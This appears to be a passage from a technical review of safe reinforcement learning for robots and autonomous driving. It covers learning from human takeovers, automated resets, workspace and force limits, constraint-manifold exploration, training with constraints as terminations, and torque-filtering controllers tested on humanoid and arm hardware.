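If a takeover marks a situation that the policy handles badly, the algorithm can practise it in a reconstruction. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with TakeVLA, a driving model that describes its next manoeuvre in words before choosing a path. A supervising program takes over for 2.5 seconds when it predicts a collision within one second, or when the car fails to slow down behind another vehicle or gets stuck. The software saves the takeover and the second before it.

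The model first learns to imitate these recordings, then practises in two-second reconstructions of the same scenes, making eight attempts at each. At every step, the reward falls by the distance from the expert's path, and by a further 30 if there is a collision. The algorithm makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, so a reckless attempt causes no damage and can't affect anyone.

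Over three rounds, the share of test routes that the car completed on time and without a violation rose from 64.8% to 73.7%. Little of this gain seems to come from trial and error. In the first round, imitation raised the overall driving score from 84.79 to 87.25, and trial and error added only 0.54. The average time to collision, a measure of safety margin, rose from 7.23 seconds to 7.99 with imitation and to 8.16 with trial and error.

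All of this, including the original drives, took place in the CARLA driving simulator. The supervising program had complete information about the simulated traffic, and no human was involved. Gao and colleagues therefore show how a system could reuse takeovers, but not how well it would cope with a real safety driver's mistakes.

A model that copies needless or late takeovers may learn to abandon good manoeuvres or react late. To address this, Ren and colleagues create alternatives by moving the human's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and by varying the car's own planned paths. A second network scores the options. During the six seconds before a takeover, the software replaces the recorded path with the best alternative if it scores clearly higher, which happened for about 34% of the examples the team checked.

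The team tested the models on 587 held-out scenes reconstructed from real takeover recordings. The original model succeeded in 70.9% of scenes, the model trained to imitate the recordings directly in 75.3%, and the model trained on the corrected recordings in 81.6%. When another vehicle cut in, direct imitation lowered the success rate from 86.9% to 84.9%, while training on the corrected recordings raised it to 92.7%. This supports the view that models can learn bad habits from raw takeovers.

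The method uses supervised learning, so it adds no trial and error. The other vehicles in the reconstructed scenes follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, although real drivers might have behaved differently if the car had corrected earlier. The results don't show whether the updated model needs fewer takeovers on the road.

### Learning to undo an action

After a takeover or a failed attempt, someone has to reset the machine. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce this work by training two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy learns to return the machine to where it started.

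The reset policy also limits what the forward policy may try. Before each action, the software estimates how well a reset would go afterwards, and it allows the action only if

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

Here s is the current state, a is the proposed action and Q_min is a threshold. If the reset reward is 1 for a successful return and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the estimated probability of returning. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and a robot is about to push a puck towards the edge of a table. If Q_reset for that push is 0.3, the software cancels the push and the reset policy takes control. Recovery RL later used a similar estimate to predict constraint violations instead of successful returns.

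A person resets the machine only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times. In a simulated pushing task, the method needed 64% fewer manual resets than the usual procedure when the reset policy had one attempt. Allowing four attempts cut the remaining resets by a factor of 2.5, although the reward fell by up to a quarter. With a simulated runner that could fall off a cliff, manual resets dropped almost to zero with no loss of reward.

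Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a machine using their method must reach a dangerous state, or a similar one, and need a manual reset before it can learn to avoid that danger. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach. All the experiments were simulated, and on a real robot the software would have to detect from imperfect sensor readings whether a reset had worked.

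In *FastRLAP*, Stachowicz, Shah and colleagues (2023) had a small radio-controlled car practise laps by itself and reset automatically after collisions. The car learned to race with less than 20 minutes of training on the course.

Fewer resets don't necessarily mean fewer violations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, let a simulated wheeled robot continue after its first collision and reset it only after the second. Its success rate in an unfamiliar environment rose from 74% to 80%, because it got more practice near difficult obstacles. The physical robots in the study only ran finished policies, so the extra collisions in training damaged nothing. Training on hardware this way would require fewer resets but cause more impacts.

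### Human corrections on robot arms

Robot arms usually stay in one place and can work within fixed boundaries, so a person can supervise them with less risk than in a moving car. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms under human supervision with HIL-SERL. The robot starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, then practises while an operator watches and steers it with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from. The algorithm learns from these corrections and from the robot's own attempts, and the robot is rewarded only for completing the task.

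The arms learned to insert memory cards, assemble furniture and fit a timing belt, among other tasks. Each policy succeeded in all 100 test trials, usually after one to two and a half hours of training, though the timing belt took six. As training progressed, the operator intervened less often and for shorter periods, and eventually stopped intervening.

The corrections mattered most for precise tasks. With ten times the usual number of demonstrations but no corrections, the success rate fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on a car dashboard task that needed two arms. It remained at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. Luo and colleagues judged live corrections impractical for teaching a robot to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower, so they did not use them. This problem limits human takeovers generally, because a movement may finish before the supervisor can react.

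The operator also has to avoid helping too much. Luo and colleagues warn that if long interventions repeatedly end in success, the algorithm overestimates the value of the states before each intervention, and training can become unstable. They recommend short, specific corrections, with the robot exploring on its own in between.

The team's computer motherboard still booted after the robot had assembled it, which suggests that training had not damaged the delicate parts, but they report no count of excessive forces or broken components. They scripted the resets for some tasks, but the operator still reset others by hand, such as the task of picking up and inserting a USB connector. For memory cards, they counted an insertion as successful before the lock engaged, so that the robot could easily pull the card out again.

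Newer methods still rely on this kind of help. *ReF-HIL* (September 2026) starts each of its five tasks with 20 successful demonstrations, after which a person makes corrections with the same kind of mouse.

### Automating the reset

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) lets robots practice without an operator. The system runs on eight identical stations, each with two robot arms and a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software. The agents first write programs that reset the task and check whether an attempt succeeded, then use those programs to test ways of training the policy.

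After the robot has pushed a graphics card into a motherboard, for example, the software resets the task by locating the card with cameras, gripping it, checking the grip from the motor torque, pulling the card out and carrying it along a collision-free path to its starting position. For some tasks, the reset starts the robot just before the hardest part, such as with a pin already held above its hole, so that the robot spends less time on movements it can already do.

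Fixed limits guard against damage during practice. If an arm leaves its permitted range, the attempt counts as a failure and an automatic reset begins. The grippers also cap the force they apply, so a robot handling a misaligned part should stall before breaking anything. Xiao and colleagues consider this essential because nobody is there to intervene, whereas Ibarz and colleagues wrote that one person usually watched each robot.

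The agents reached a 99% success rate on tasks including pin insertion and cutting a zip tie. A robot could retry up to eight times within an attempt, so this figure includes successes that followed failed tries. Using eight stations instead of one cut the time to learn pin insertion nearly perfectly from more than 1.5 hours to about 40 minutes, but that adds up to about 5.3 station-hours. The arms were idle for part of that time, but total wear may still have been greater than with a single station.

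People still set up each task. They assess the agents' reset and checking programs, record a few minutes of successes and failures, and specify how accurate and fast the success check must be. Xiao and colleagues describe this as a one-time effort that they can spread across all the robots. They don't report how many hours it took or how often someone had to repair a station or free a stuck part, but their acknowledgements thank five people for operating the fleet.

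## Fixed limits and command filters

Human supervision takes hours of attention, and some movements finish before a person can react. Software can instead enforce certain limits at every step. For a robot arm, the simplest protection is to keep the gripper within a box-shaped region.

### A box around the workspace

Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, used such a box while an arm learned to lift a foam block, open a drawer and hang a cloth on a hook. The box covered the range of gripper positions and rotations in 10 to 30 human demonstrations of each task, plus a fixed margin at each end. For the cloth task, they also blocked the space just under the hook, where the arm would have hit the metal.

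The robot earned a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Leaving the permitted region ended the attempt, so it scored the same as running out of time. There was no penalty per time step, so the robot could not gain by ending an attempt early, as a walking robot with a poorly designed reward can by falling. After 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes of motion, the robot hung the cloth in 85% of tests, compared with 65% for imitation alone. Hu and colleagues don't report how often it reached the boundary.

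Researchers still use workspace limits. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an operator took over only when a robot hand was about to leave its workspace or drop an object. The software learned to predict these takeovers, and training steered the policy away from states where a takeover was likely. When the robot learned to pull a drawer, the operator controlled 1.8% of steps at the end of training, compared with 11.3% without the prediction. Each figure comes from a single training run.

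For legged robots, *SHOES* (2026) picks random target points inside a rectangle and commands the robot to walk towards them. The policy receives only a speed command and has no information about the rectangle, so the robot stays inside only if it follows its commands reasonably well.

A box also doesn't limit how hard an arm pushes on objects inside it. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), which trained an arm to assemble an industrial connector, adds a force limit that tightens on contact:

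F_lim = α(|F_meas|) · F_max

Here F_max is the hardware's fixed limit, F_meas is the measured contact force, and α falls from 1 as that force rises. Suppose F_max is 50 newtons and α = 1/(1 + F_meas/50). The scaled limit, αF_max, is 50 newtons in free space and about 33 when the arm is pressing with 25. If the policy keeps commanding the largest allowed force against a rigid part, the contact force settles at about 31 newtons, although it may briefly reach 50 at first contact.

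### Exploring only along safe directions

Ending an attempt at the edge of a box stops the robot only after it has crossed the limit. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, instead change what the policy's actions mean, so that even a random action should keep the robot within its limits. They write each limit as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the robot's state, and add a slack variable μ, which measures the remaining room:

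k(s) + μ = 0, with μ ≥ 0

If a gripper is 30 cm from a wall, μ is 30 cm. Moving 1 cm closer must reduce μ by 1 cm. The combinations of s and μ that satisfy the equation form a smooth surface, the constraint manifold, and the policy can only choose a direction along it. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by the same team, compares this to a point that stays on a sphere as long as it moves along the sphere's surface.

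For a gripper that moves only towards or away from the wall, the rule multiplies the policy's speed command by

α(μ) / √(1 + α(μ)²)

The designer chooses α, which must be zero at the limit and grow with distance. With α = 10μ, the gripper moves at 95% of the commanded speed when it is 30 cm from the wall, slows to 10% when it is 1 cm away, and stops at the wall. When the arm can move in several directions, it can still slide along the wall at close range. The full controller also counteracts drift towards a limit and pulls the robot back after a small violation.

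In a simple simulation, an α with a gentle slope slowed the robot so much that it failed to reach its target in time. A steep slope leaves the robot more freedom, but the safe directions then change quickly near a limit, so the controller has to update more often. A digital controller holds each command for a short interval, and the robot moves slightly off the surface during that time, so violations can be very small but not exactly zero.

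### Air hockey on a real arm

Liu and colleagues tested the method on a KUKA arm that learned to hit an air hockey puck into a goal. The arm's 21 constraints covered its joint angles, the height of its wrist and elbow, and the edges of the table. The policy first trained in simulation, where it scored in 87% of attempts. On the real table, it scored in 12%, mainly because small differences between the simulated and real movements of the arm and puck spoiled its aim.

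The team then continued training on hardware for 3,000 attempts, which took about 24 hours. A second robot with a vacuum gripper put the puck back, and ENPIRE later used similar automated resets. Performance was worse after 500 attempts than at the start, but by the end the arm scored in 71% of attempts. A conventional planner scored in 30%, although it hit the puck faster.

After every 500 training attempts, the team evaluated the policy over 100 attempts, and the largest violation in these evaluations stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that a fast arm can improve on hardware without breaking its limits. It doesn't show that the arm could have started from random behaviour, which the team estimated would have taken over 100 hours of training. The reported figures cover only the evaluations, not the training attempts between them, though the same restriction on actions applied to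 both.

The method depends on an accurate model of how the arm moves. In simulation, the team deliberately gave the controller wrong values for the arm's maximum speed. When the value was too high, the controller commanded movements the arm couldn't make, and violations increased. When it was too low, violations were generally rarer, but the arm hit the puck more slowly. With the correct value, the arm broke a limit in 0.1% of training attempts.

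The method also considers only the next step. In another simulation, a robot had to reach a target among ten obstacles that moved up to 50% faster than it could. It succeeded in 87% of attempts when it knew the obstacles' exact speeds and in 24% when it treated them as stationary. Sometimes several obstacles closed in at once and left no safe action.

### Limits learned in simulation

Another approach is to teach the policy to respect the limits before it reaches the robot. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations, train a walking policy in simulation and give every violation a chance of ending all later reward. The simulated robot keeps moving, but the algorithm counts its future rewards for less:

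δ = max_i p_i · min(c_i / c_i,max, 1)

Here δ is the probability of losing the remaining reward, c_i is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, and c_i,max is a running average of the largest recent violations of that limit. The designer sets p_i, the highest probability for that limit. Solo-12, the small quadruped in the study, had a torque limit of 3 newton-metres per joint. Suppose a joint reaches 3.6 newton-metres, c_i,max is 1.2, and p_i is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.125, so all reward from that step onwards counts for 87.5% of its value. Ten such steps in a row would reduce the value of later reward to about 26%.

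A penalty proportional to the violation lets the policy learn which of two bad actions is less bad. When the team instead ended all reward at any violation, the policy learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit. The team therefore set p_i to 1 only for hard foot impacts and for collisions of the knees or body. For the other limits, they raised p_i from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

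The physical Solo-12 then crossed stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. Two versions of the policy both had low rates of torque-limit violations. One succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the limit 0.5% of the time. The other succeeded more often, in 90.6% of attempts, but also exceeded the limit more often, at 1.7% of the time, rising to 3.4% on the platform.

Training of this kind discourages violations but doesn't prevent them. The simulated policy still exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time on flat ground. Once training ends, the penalty has no effect, and nothing checks the policy's commands before they reach the motors. If the real robot is heavier than the simulated one or lands differently, its joints may need more torque than they did in training.

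### Filtering each command

A command filter checks every command while the robot is running. Acc-CBF-QP, from Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, works with an existing policy and needs no retraining. On the Unitree H1, a full-sized humanoid, the policy chooses target joint positions 40 times a second. The software calculates the motor torques that would move the joints towards those targets. An optimiser then solves this problem 400 times a second:

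minimise ‖τ − τ_policy‖² subject to every limit

Here τ_policy is the list of torques the policy proposes, and τ is the list the robot uses. If the proposed torques satisfy every limit, the filter does not change them. Otherwise, it replaces them with the nearest torques that do. A second version finds the nearest joint accelerations instead. On the H1, one calculation takes about 0.35 of the 2.5 milliseconds available, whereas the forward prediction for the A1's recovery controller was too slow to run on that robot.

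The limits cover torque, joint position, joint speed and collisions between parts of the body. Torque limits apply directly to the command, but a joint's speed can't change instantly, so the filter limits its acceleration:

acceleration ≤ λ(limit − speed)

The constant λ sets how quickly a joint may approach its limit. Suppose λ is 10 per second and the limit is 2 rad/s. At 1 rad/s, the joint may accelerate at up to 10 rad/s². At 1.9 rad/s, it may accelerate at no more than 1 rad/s², and at 2 rad/s it may not accelerate at all. If it reaches 2.1 rad/s, it must slow down at a rate of at least 1 rad/s².

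The position rule also accounts for how fast the joint is moving:

acceleration ≤ −λ · speed + (λ²/4)(limit − position)

With the same λ, a joint that is 0.1 rad from its limit and moving towards it at 0.5 rad/s must decelerate at 2.5 rad/s² or more, so it starts braking before it reaches the limit.

### How model error causes an overshoot

To turn an acceleration into a torque, the filter needs the robot's mass, the distribution of that mass and the outside forces on the robot. If the model is wrong, the joint accelerates differently from the calculation. If the error never exceeds δ̄, the joint's speed stays within this bound:

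speed ≤ limit + δ̄/λ

This assumes that the joint starts within its limit and that the optimiser always finds a solution. Suppose the error is at most 0.5 rad/s² and λ is still 10. The speed can then reach 2 + 0.5/10 = 2.05 rad/s. At that speed, the filter commands a deceleration of 0.5 rad/s², the error cancels it, and the speed stops rising. A larger λ reduces the overshoot but lets the joint accelerate harder near the limit.

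The filter reduces the error by estimating unexplained forces from the difference between the robot's expected and actual motion. This estimate lags when forces change suddenly, such as when a foot hits the ground. Muraccioli and colleagues suspect that this lag contributes to the violations that remain on hardware.

### Results on the Unitree H1

The H1's walking policy was trained with Constraints as Terminations, so the experiment tests whether limits learned in simulation hold on the robot. The team ran the policy for about one minute with each version of the filter and one minute without it, both on the robot and in simulation. The table gives violations per second, with simulated results in brackets.

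| Limit | No filter | Nearest torque | Nearest acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Joint speed | 1.05 (0) | 0.80 (0) | 1.32 (0) |
| Self-collision | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Torque | 8.97 (3.14) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Total | 10.04 (3.14) | 0.80 (0) | 1.32 (0) |

Without a filter, the same policy had more than three times as many violations on the robot as in simulation. This is direct evidence that the reality gap raises violations, though it comes from one policy on one robot. Torque gives the fairest comparison because the policy had trained with a torque limit. Its torque violations still nearly tripled. Its joint-speed violations also reflect the lack of a speed limit in training.

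One likely cause of the gap is that the robot's mass differed from the manufacturer's model by more than 8 kg, or over 10% of the robot's weight. The team added the known missing masses to the model and used the corrected version for both training and filtering, but it was still imperfect.

The better version of the filter reduced total violations by 92%, almost entirely by removing torque violations. The filter controls torque directly, whereas a joint's speed also depends on how the real body responds. Without a filter, there were roughly 63 speed violations per minute. The nearest-torque version reduced this by only 24%, to about 48, and the nearest-acceleration version raised it by 26%, to about 79. One short run of each is not enough to show that either version changed the rate of speed violations.

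The nearest-acceleration version relies more heavily on the model, which may explain its weaker result. On hardware, it changed the policy's torques by an average of 12.4 newton-metres across all joints combined, compared with 2.6 for the other version. The test was mild. The robot's arms and torso stayed still, and its commanded speed was zero, though it drifted as it stepped.

### Preventing a shutdown on the Kinova arm

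The filter worked better on a Kinova Gen3, a seven-jointed arm bolted in place. The arm's policy came from another project and had been trained without safety limits. When the team started the arm in a posture not used in training, without the filter, one joint passed its limit and the built-in protection shut the arm down. With either version of the filter, the joint stayed within its limit and the arm kept running.

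The filter also interfered little with ordinary movements. The arm moved back and forth ten times between two points 20 cm apart, and the filtered paths varied about as much as the policy's own paths did from one repetition to the next. The arm is an easier case than a humanoid because its base is fixed and it has no feet striking the ground.

### Falls and impossible commands

A robot can stay within its joint limits and still fall over. In simulation, the team commanded the H1 to walk fast in 200 trials per controller, and ended a trial if the robot fell, collided with itself or clearly exceeded a joint limit. The unfiltered policy lasted a median of 2.59 seconds, and every trial ended in a joint violation or a collision. The two controllers with the filter lasted medians of 2.96 and 3.10 seconds, and every trial ended in a fall.

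The filter prevented the violations, but this difference does not mean that it improved the robot's balance. When the team let the unfiltered policy continue after violations, it lasted about as long as the filtered versions. A robot that must stay upright would still need something like a recovery controller.

Sometimes no command satisfies all the limits. For example, a joint moving quickly towards its end stop may need to decelerate at 40 rad/s² when its motor can manage only 30. On simulated uneven ground, the optimiser found no solution about 5% of the time with the nearest-torque version and 11% with the other. The software then either damped the joints or returned to the policy's command with a cap on torque. Neither fallback guarantees that the remaining limits are met. The robot lasted a median of 10 to 11 seconds with or without the filter.

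### Filters during learning

Muraccioli and colleagues tested their filter only on finished policies, so the results don't show how many violations it would prevent while a robot is learning. They expect that adding it early in training could restrict exploration too much. A policy trained with a filter may also come to rely on it, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues gave a similar warning about watchdogs.

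Other researchers have used filters during training. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found that a learned filter greatly reduced training violations on the simulated Safety Gymnasium benchmark, though the filter had no formal guarantee. In *CBF-RL*, Ames (2025) trained a policy with both a filter and a reward for safer actions, then ran it on a Unitree G1 humanoid without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs. Removing the filter saves computation at run time, but the robot then depends on what the policy learned, and learning alone did not keep the H1 within its torque limits.

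Guiding the policy towards sensible movements can also make exploration safer. In *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Asayesh, Darani and colleagues (2026) reward a robot arm for moving towards a short path that an imitation policy predicts, and give it a larger reward for completing the task. They report fewer safety violations than with earlier methods, but the guidance doesn't block dangerous commands.

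In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) enforce the limits throughout learning, even when the model of the robot's motion is uncertain. Their algorithm draws several possible models and requires the policy to satisfy the constraints in all of them. If the robot's mass were uncertain, for example, the policy would have to be safe for both a light and a heavy version. They prove that the method is safe with high probability under certain mathematical conditions, and test it in simulation and on robotic hardware.
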